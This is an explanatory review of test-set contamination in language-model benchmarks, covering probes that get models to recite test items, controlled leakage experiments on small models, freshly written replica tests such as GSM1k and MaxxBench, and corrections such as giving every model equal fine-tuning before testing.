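Indirect evidence of this kind is easy to overinterpret. Liang and colleagues found that models were much better at naming the file that needed changing on SWE-bench Verified than on problems from elsewhere. Memorisation would explain this, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* notes that the problems could also differ in their source projects, their length or how complex the fix is. People had picked the SWE-bench Verified problems because they were clearly specified, which could make the right file easier to find.

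### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public Python projects. A model gets the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check the model's change. The original fix, known as the gold patch, is public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and included a guess that it was added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, a framework for building websites. OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes, which are public and aren't part of the benchmark.

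OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. GPT-5 could rewrite the standing instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 could adjust its approach. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for hints from GPT-5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

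GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact code change in the right class and method, including a check for a missing password that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

Claude Opus 4.5 was given the ID of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and a short description of the issue. It named the file and the method, then quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word.

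Given only an ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the task description and the patch, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the correct line numbers.

Gemini's answer is the best evidence of the three, because the prompt gave no clue to the content. A good programmer could have worked out much of GPT-5.2's patch from the hint. Claude's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fix consisted of deleting the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines were already in Astropy's public code, and every model that takes the test can read them. Claude's recall shows that it trained on Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

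Even Gemini may never have trained on the benchmark itself. Each task ID combines a project's name with the number of the code change, so a model could have learned to connect the ID to the change by training on GitHub, where the projects are hosted. This makes little difference to the score, because the solution was in the training data either way.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because many of the hidden tests were flawed. It published examples but not how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so readers can't tell how far the contamination extends. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found rarer and milder cases, with no complete patch reproduced word for word. This suggests that the earlier results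 didn't arise only because GPT-5 led the models to the answers, although the newer benchmark's tasks are longer and may also be harder to reproduce from memory.

### Base models that recite other test questions

Qin and colleagues used a method that reveals nothing to the model about the test items being checked for. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and their software stops the model after its answer. Qin and colleagues instead let the models write until they reached the output limit. A base model will naturally continue with more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether it made those up or reproduced other questions from the test.

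The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, the reference answer, and either all the answer options or the accompanying passage together. In programming tests, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program didn't count. The researchers ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. They excluded everything in the prompt and counted each item once, however often it appeared.

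They tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of items leaked on eight of them.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| GPQA (main set) | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
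| MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Baidu's ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and DeepSeek's model recited 15. Both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble", which a model inventing its own problem would be unlikely to produce. In one run on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, ERNIE answered the question and then wrote out the next 15 in the order of the test file, 14 of them perfectly. The order suggests that whole test files had entered its training data, but it doesn't show how they got there or whether anyone included them on purpose. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average fell from the highest of the four models to the lowest.

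The matches in the WinoGrande row don't show that the models trained on the benchmark. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and one twin asks who gets the easier cases while the other asks who gets the harder ones. A model that is given one twin in the prompt can produce the other without having trained on either. All four models score about the same on WinoGrande, including the two that reproduce little from the other benchmarks, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

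HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a short passage, shows why the researchers required models to reproduce more than the question as evidence of training on a benchmark. Each of the four models wrote out between 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of the passages, but never with the full set of endings. The passages come from how-to articles and video captions, so a model may have seen them there instead of in the benchmark.

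The strict rule can also hide exposure. HumanEval+ uses largely the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE's rate is 96.3 per cent on HumanEval but only 6.1 per cent on HumanEval+, although the model had plainly been exposed to the problems. Someone who tested only HumanEval+ might have concluded that it had little exposure to them. Qin and colleagues warn that even a rate of zero means only that their probe found nothing.

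### Hidden grading rules

Some benchmarks for AI agents hide their grading checks from the agent. If an agent states a requirement that appears only in those checks, it may have learned that requirement in training.

In a report dated 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for such statements on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Qin and colleagues, Kimi K3.1 presented hidden grading rules as part of its instructions in 23.3 per cent of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task file was edited to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the original rule. This is the stronger finding, because a model that had merely guessed a sensible requirement should abandon it once the task says otherwise.

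Qin and colleagues repeated the search with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, making one attempt per task. They first had each model solve 63 tasks normally, while an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that the model couldn't have found in its instructions or tool output. The judge flagged K3.1 Pro on 9 tasks (14.3 per cent) and K3 on 1 (1.6 per cent). If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

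They then wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received. Out of 66 tasks, the judge flagged K3.1 Pro on 34 (51.5 per cent) and K3 on 6 (9.1 per cent). A model prompted this way may well invent plausible instructions, some of which will match a hidden rule by chance. K3's rate is a rough estimate of how often that happens, assuming K3 hadn't seen the rules.

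Some rules are also easier to guess than others. On a task asking for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so the match isn't conclusive. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the model's result on a task about beta radiation in food. The model had a physical reason to apply an extra correction but rejected it, because it mistakenly treated the correction as forbidden by its instructions. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden tests accept.

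We can't tell how a model learned a rule just from the fact that it recalls it. The hidden tests may have been in its training text. GPT-5.2's edit_only parameter came from release notes, and some rules here could have come from a similar public source. A model could also learn a rule by practising with the real grader during reinforcement learning, without ever reading the tests.

### How far to trust a clean result

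When a model recites long, distinctive items that it wasn't shown, the evaluator can be nearly certain that it was exposed. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a model trained on a benchmark, and the probe catches half of the models that did. If the probe finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43 per cent

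The share of contaminated benchmarks that these checks detect is usually unknown and varies with the kind of model. One check is to let a model keep writing after it answers a benchmark question and see whether it reproduces other questions from the benchmark. This works on base models because they keep producing questions, but chat models normally stop after answering and may refuse to recite benchmark text.

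Landgrebe and Smith report that a systematic review of 55 studies found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. They have a reason to stress the weakness of benchmarks, since their book argues that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, but the review's conclusion fits the cases here. People found the GPQA leak in Soofi S by reading the data. It didn't show up in the score curves, and n-gram matching and the order test would probably have missed it too.

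Outsiders usually can't check whether a benchmark was in a model's training data, so they have to rely on what developers report about their own checks. Angulo and colleagues scored 41 documents on how well they disclosed contamination, including 12 system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Documents earned only partial credit for saying that the developer had dealt with contamination without saying how, or for giving the date on which the training data ended without comparing it with the dates of the test items. This standard is sensible because "we removed test data" could describe a search for exact 13-word matches, which can miss a test item if two of its words are changed.

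## Estimating how much exposure raised a score

Soofi S's developers would have needed to train a second model the same way, but without the leaked questions, to find out how many of Soofi S's 11 extra points on GPQA-Diamond came from the leak. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers have mostly run this experiment on small models, adding a benchmark to the training data on purpose.

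### How the number of copies affects accuracy

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and a model has to write out a solution to each one instead of picking an option. They kept the total amount of training text the same for each model size, so the copies replaced web text.

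With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies it jumped to near the maximum.

The researchers then altered the test problems, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers in the other. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04 per cent, regardless of the model's size or how many copies it had seen. The models had memorised the text of the solutions. They may also have learned a little mathematics, but the experiment couldn't have shown it, because models this small can solve hardly any MATH problems.

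The collapse on reworded problems doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Chai and colleagues, where reworded leaks raised scores as much as exact copies did. Their Mistral model was already fairly capable and only had to choose among options. A model that has to reproduce a whole memorised solution depends much more on the problem's exact wording.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of exposure. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies made up about 21 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 2 per cent of the largest model's. At 3,162 copies, the test set made up nearly two thirds of the largest model's training text. No developer would do that by accident, so the lower end of the range matters more in practice.

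### Why loss falls before accuracy rises

At that lower end, the copies had a clear effect on loss even though accuracy barely moved. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the test set at each number of copies, R:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^−α(R)

Here C is the computing power used in training. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For uncontaminated models, E was 3.594. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below that. If the curve holds, a single copy lowered the loss more than any amount of extra training on clean text could. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.0347.

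That is a large extrapolation from a few small models, with only one training run for each combination of model size and number of copies. Memorisation also may not explain the whole effect. Ordinary web text contains few worked solutions in MATH's format, so one copy of the test also teaches a model what such solutions look like, which would lower the loss on new problems as well.

Loss is an average over individual tokens, but a correct answer usually requires many tokens in a row without a serious error. Suppose a memorised solution has 100 tokens and the model has the same chance of producing each one correctly.

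| Chance of each correct token | Loss | Chance of the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

Most of the fall in loss happens while the chance of a complete solution is still close to zero. Real models do a little better than this because a different solution with the same answer also counts, but they follow the same pattern. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on a test that requires long answers.

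The same arithmetic explains the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. The main results used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. Accuracy held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, models trained on 10 copies or fewer lost about half their accuracy, while the accuracy of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens.

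Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason, and suggest that evaluators could use it as a stress test that takes little effort. The test would need calibrating first, because a strong model that has memorised a solution can depart from the memorised text and still work out the answer, so its score might hardly fall.

The experiment also revealed a scoring error. The widely used software that marked the answers gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70 per cent. Developers fixed the error in August 2025, so older MATH scores from that software may be too low, and comparing scores from before and after the fix could show a gain unrelated to ability or exposure.

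### Multiple-choice questions need fewer copies

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the gain more directly. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, inserted some into the training data, repeating some more often than others, and held out 10,000. They then tested each model on both the inserted and the held-out questions. Because the two groups had the same mix of benchmarks, the difference in accuracy between them is a good estimate of how much exposure raised the score.

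| Parameters | Unleaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the largest model's score by almost 16 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it assigns the correct option even a slightly higher probability than the others, so weak memorization can be enough.

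The table also shows why nobody can correct for contamination by subtracting a standard amount from every score. Four copies raised the largest model's score by 16 points and the smallest model's by 6. With 144 copies, the smallest model gained more, 54 points against 43, because it started lowest and all the models ended up near the maximum.

### How models forget a leaked test

Those models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal. Developers now usually train on much more text, which weakens the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, but at 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

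To test whether the models were forgetting, Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training, then continued with new, clean text. After another five Chinchilla amounts of this text, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no measurable advantage. Part of the effect remained when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

They repeated this with OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then ran 13 per cent of its remaining training, which removed 87 per cent of the gain. A gain of about 2 points remained on two benchmarks, with no significant gain on the other two. A later study, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), also found that models forget contaminated questions over the course of training.

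One cause is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Whatever the model learned at one step therefore fades over later steps. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, the share left after T steps is

(1 − γλ)^T

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this formula implies, and stronger weight decay sped it up. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a far larger model than any they could train, has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. They call this analysis heuristic because they had no way to test it.

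Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training on fresh text weakens the effect of contamination on MATH. Longer training lowered the test loss of clean models and raised that of heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems similarly lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. A developer who checked only the original test would have concluded that the extra training had done harm, even though most of the contaminated models got better at predicting solutions to altered problems they had never seen.

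### Larger models and translation

The largest of these controlled studies concerns translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first searched the data for their test sentences and removed the roughly 10 per cent that were already there. They then added test sentences at chosen points in training, each time starting from a saved version of the clean model.

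Leaking sentences into the training data together with their reference translations raised the smaller model's score by up to about 9 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference. It raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points, and the larger model's average gain was 2.5 times the smaller model's. Leaking only the original sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

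The timing of the copies also affected the score. When all the copies came at one point in training, the score rose sharply and then fell. Spreading them evenly through training left the largest gain at the end, and Bordt and colleagues also found that examples repeated at intervals were the hardest to forget. This is worrying because developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads out any leaked copies.

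The model also needed some existing ability in a language to benefit from a leaked test. For Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which the researchers had left out of the training data, even 100 copies of the test brought no real improvement. But in the other languages, the models were worse at translating out of English than into it, and the leak raised their scores more in that weaker direction. The gain from a leak therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with ability.

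### From small models to the largest ones

In these experiments, larger models gain more from a given number of copies, and longer training removes more of that gain. The largest commercial models have far more parameters and train on far more text, so both effects should be stronger in them, and no small experiment can show which is larger. The answer could easily depend on when the test leaked. If it leaked early in pretraining, the gain can fade over trillions of later tokens, but the GPQA questions in Soofi S entered in a late phase, so less training followed them.

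Small models also don't show how memory and skill combine. When a 344-million-parameter model scores well on MATH, nearly all of its score is exposure gain. A far more capable model has less room to gain because it could solve many of the problems anyway. None of these studies covers reinforcement learning.

More generally, the same leak can add nothing to a score or add 50 points, depending on the answer format, the timing and the model. When a developer reports that 3 per cent of a benchmark was in the training data, readers therefore learn very little about how much this raised the score.

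### Comparing leaked and unleaked questions

Developers sometimes estimate the gain by splitting a benchmark into questions they found in the training data and questions they didn't, then comparing the scores. According to Bordt and colleagues, Meta used this kind of approach for Llama 3 and estimated gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. Unlike the questions the researchers leaked, the questions found in training data weren't chosen at random. Questions that people copy around the web may be easier or better known. The search can also miss reworded copies, so those questions are counted as clean.

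Qin and colleagues applied a harsher correction, giving no credit for recited questions. This lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, and its GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2. The corrected GSM8K score isn't an estimate of ability, because the correction treats every recited problem as one the model couldn't have solved by itself.

The same figures allow a fairer comparison. The model recited 80.1 per cent of GSM8K, so the 17.2 points come from the other 19.9 per cent of the questions:

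17.2 / 19.9 = 86%

On the recited questions the same calculation gives about 92 per cent. The difference is 6 points, far from 74. That difference could understate the effect of exposure, because a model that recites four fifths of a test has probably seen the rest as well. If it has, exposure raised both scores, and most of the gain cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### GSM1k and newly written questions

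A better comparison uses questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, then one of the main tests of mathematical reasoning. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and, without using language models, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. From 2,108 drafts it kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The team called the new test GSM1k and kept it private at first.

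A fresh replica is only useful if it is as hard as the original, so the team checked GSM1k against GSM8K in several ways. People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. These averages suggest that GSM1k is slightly easier, if anything. But with so few people, the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems if we treat the two averages as independent, so GSM1k could also be a little harder.

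The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even a model with an inflated score had learned a good deal of arithmetic.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept test data away from only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it was trained on the old ones.

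Copied questions probably didn't cause all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a comparatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and that training may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but showed almost no drop.

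Whatever a model gained by practising this kind of problem raises its score on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so the drop in score between them leaves out that part of the exposure gain. The parallel form that Koretz and colleagues used has the same limitation.

### MaxxBench and the need for an unexposed model

Writing new questions is harder for programming, where one task can take an expert hours. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, instead alters 89 existing tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. It changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

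According to *Epoch AI*, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions were never added to the public projects they concern. Models therefore can't learn the solutions from those projects, as many did with SWE-bench Verified, although developers can still train models on similar tasks.

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues reran the comparison with two models.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
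|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

They suggest that both models may be overfitted to the benchmark. That is possible, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The extra requirement adds a chance for error, so a programmer who had never seen either version might also do worse on the altered one.

The comparison also doesn't show that Kimi's score is the more inflated one, because the two drops differ by only 2.5 points. If the change in a model's success rate varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, then with 89 tasks each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between the drops has a standard error of about 6.

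*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows how large a score gap difficulty alone could produce. It sets 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in deliberately awkward ones, such as Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved every problem in Python and at most 11 per cent in any of the awkward languages. Python is vastly more common in training data, but the other languages were also designed to be hard to use, so the 89-point gap cannot be treated as an exposure gain.

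To separate difficulty from exposure, an evaluator needs a model that has had no exposure to the original tasks. Its drop shows how much harder the altered ones are. The evaluator subtracts that from the other model's drop, a calculation that economists call difference-in-differences:

exposure gain = (old − new for the tested model) − (old − new for the unexposed model)

Nobody has published results for such a model on MaxxBench, so the controls in this table are invented.

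| Unexposed model's drop | Estimated gain, DeepSeek | Estimated gain, Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (70 to 68) | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| 10 points (70 to 60) | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 14 points (70 to 56) | −0.7 | 1.8 |

The same published scores are consistent with a large exposure gain or with none. Even the middle row would be weak evidence, because subtracting the control's drop adds the sampling error of that drop. If that error is also about 4 points, each estimate has a standard error of about 6 points.

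### What can go wrong with the control

The calculation assumes that the changes cost both models the same number of points, which is unlikely if one is much weaker. Suppose the control falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Subtracting those 5 points leaves Kimi with an estimated gain of 10.8. But a fall from 10 to 5 per cent is large for a weak model. On the logit scale from item response theory, the altered tasks are harder by

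ln(0.10 / 0.90) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 0.75

Adding 0.75 logits to Kimi's result on the altered tasks gives an expected score of about 82 per cent on the originals. It actually scored 83.8, so the estimated gain falls from 10.8 points to about 2.

A control that scores zero is no use on either scale, because its score cannot fall. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of how coding models cope with realistic user requests, left out DeepSWE for this reason. Only 19 DeepSWE tasks suited the study, and the best of its four models solved none of them in their original form. GSM1k's controls have a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they regarded as too old to have seen GSM8K, and found almost no difference between the models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. Both models are weak at arithmetic, so this result is only modest evidence that the two tests are equally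 difficult.

The easiest unexposed models to find are old ones, which are usually weak because of their age. On some tests, unexposed people can serve as the comparison instead, as pupils in two other districts did for Koretz and colleagues. Programmers who had never seen DeepSWE could do the same for MaxxBench, though this would be expensive.

Even with a perfect control, altered tasks can also overstate how much exposure raised a score. A model that remembers the original solution may apply it where it no longer works, as Kimi K3.1 did when it kept following a grading rule that an edited task contradicted. Such a model would do worse on the altered task than one that had never seen the original, so the drop in its score would include this penalty as well as the gain from exposure.

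Kocyigit and colleagues trained a clean control model for each contaminated translation model, with the same design and most of the same training. They compared the models on the leaked test from 2023 and a new test from 2024. Training on the leaked sentences might also have made the models better at translation, but that should have raised their scores on the 2024 test as well. The average improvement was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the leaked test than on the new one. They add that a BLEU point doesn't represent the same change in quality everywhere on the scale, so the exact figure needs some caution.

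### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

Without a control like this, contamination can mislead research that isn't about benchmarks. In June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a strange result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, rose by about 21 points. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

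A random reward contains no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues thought the training was strengthening useful habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code.

A month later, Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered another explanation, that the model had already seen the test questions in training. They gave the Qwen2.5 model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in about 55 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent for a Llama model. The Qwen2.5 model's rate fell to zero on questions from a benchmark published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards still helped, but random ones no longer did.

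The temperature results suggest how a random reward could raise a score on memorised questions. If the training makes a model choose its most likely next words more often, it acts much like a lower temperature, and the model departs less often from solutions it has memorised. This is only a plausible mechanism, and it doesn't rule out the first explanation. The new arithmetic problems were also a different kind of task from MATH-500, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not have helped with them.

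Several research groups had been using Qwen2.5 to compare training methods, with the original model as the baseline. Both versions have seen the same leaked questions, so the gains from exposure should cancel unless the new training changes how well the model retrieves what it has memorised. Qin and colleagues now warn that researchers can't assume any public base model is a clean starting point.

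## Correcting comparisons for unequal preparation

Researchers who can't find a clean model can still try to compare exposed models more fairly. They can give every model the same preparation for the test to cancel differences in practice, or address leaked questions by removing credit for those a model has already seen.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used equal practice to remove newer base models' leads over older ones, which were about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They estimated each lead by fitting this formula to the results of their 56 models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters:

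A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

A is a model's accuracy and r is the score from guessing. C is the compute used for pretraining, which the researchers estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. An older model's accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

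The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to within half a point of zero on both benchmarks.

Giving both models further practice before comparing them works only if practice eventually stops helping. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points, and two models would both score 50 without it. The older model has had no practice and scores 50, while the newer one has already gained 18 points from practice and scores 68. After plenty of further practice, both score 70. Those scores still include the 20 points from practice, so they don't estimate how well either model would do on unfamiliar questions. Only the difference between them, here zero, is meaningful.

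Badly chosen training settings could have produced the same result by lowering the newer models' scores. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse after fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, so the researchers used a tenth of that rate for those models. They also ran a check on MMLU that favoured the newer models, giving each one the best of five learning rates while the older models kept their original settings. This only moved the newer models from half a point behind to half a point ahead.

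The choice of November 2023 as the cut-off didn't matter much either, since cut-offs in September 2023 and January 2024 gave similar results. The researchers picked November because that is about when developers' reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining.

### Two checks on the correction

In one check, the researchers tested the correction on an advantage that certainly came from practice. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then applied the correction by giving both groups the full practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

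The other check changed the test format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, in which the model never sees a list of options. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's style, where the model picks from listed options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Training the models on multiple-choice questions removed nearly all of that lead.

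Conversely, when the researchers scored MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Since the questions were the same, most of that lead came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge of the subjects.

This also makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain most of the lead. A model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in both formats, although it might have gained more in the format it had seen.

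### Effects on measured progress

Giving models equal practice before testing changed their MMLU rankings by an average of 4.8 places, and one model's by 16. Before this correction, every Pythia model scored at about chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than both Pythia and Llama 2. After it, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

To measure progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best accuracy at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models. The area between the two lines shows how much the newer models had improved on the older ones. After the correction, this area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

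The measure holds pretraining compute constant, so the five-sixths of the progress it leaves out can include gains that users care about. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to pretrain, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and is far cheaper to run.

The correction also affects claims about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. On some benchmarks, models score near chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve quickly. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After further training on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores before this training and 95 per cent after it.

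Accuracy can hide steady improvement until the right answer becomes the model's first choice. This earlier explanation for the sudden jumps can't fully explain the one on MMLU, because that jump remained when the researchers used the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives to each option. A chance-level score is therefore weak evidence that a small model lacks the knowledge a benchmark tests, since the model may only need practice with the format.

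### The argument from altitude training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think evaluators should accept that developers train models for benchmarks, much as sport accepted altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train. Competition pushes developers to train for benchmarks, and nobody can reliably detect or prevent it, so the researchers propose giving every model the same benchmark training before comparing them.

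Giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing goes further than letting every developer prepare for the benchmark, which still favours developers with better means of preparing. Equal fine-tuning shows which model would do best after the same preparation, but a company choosing a model to use as it is mainly wants to know which one performs best now, however it was trained.

### Whether benchmarks then agree on a ranking

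If unequal preparation distorts rankings, equalizing it should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, then tested it on that benchmark.

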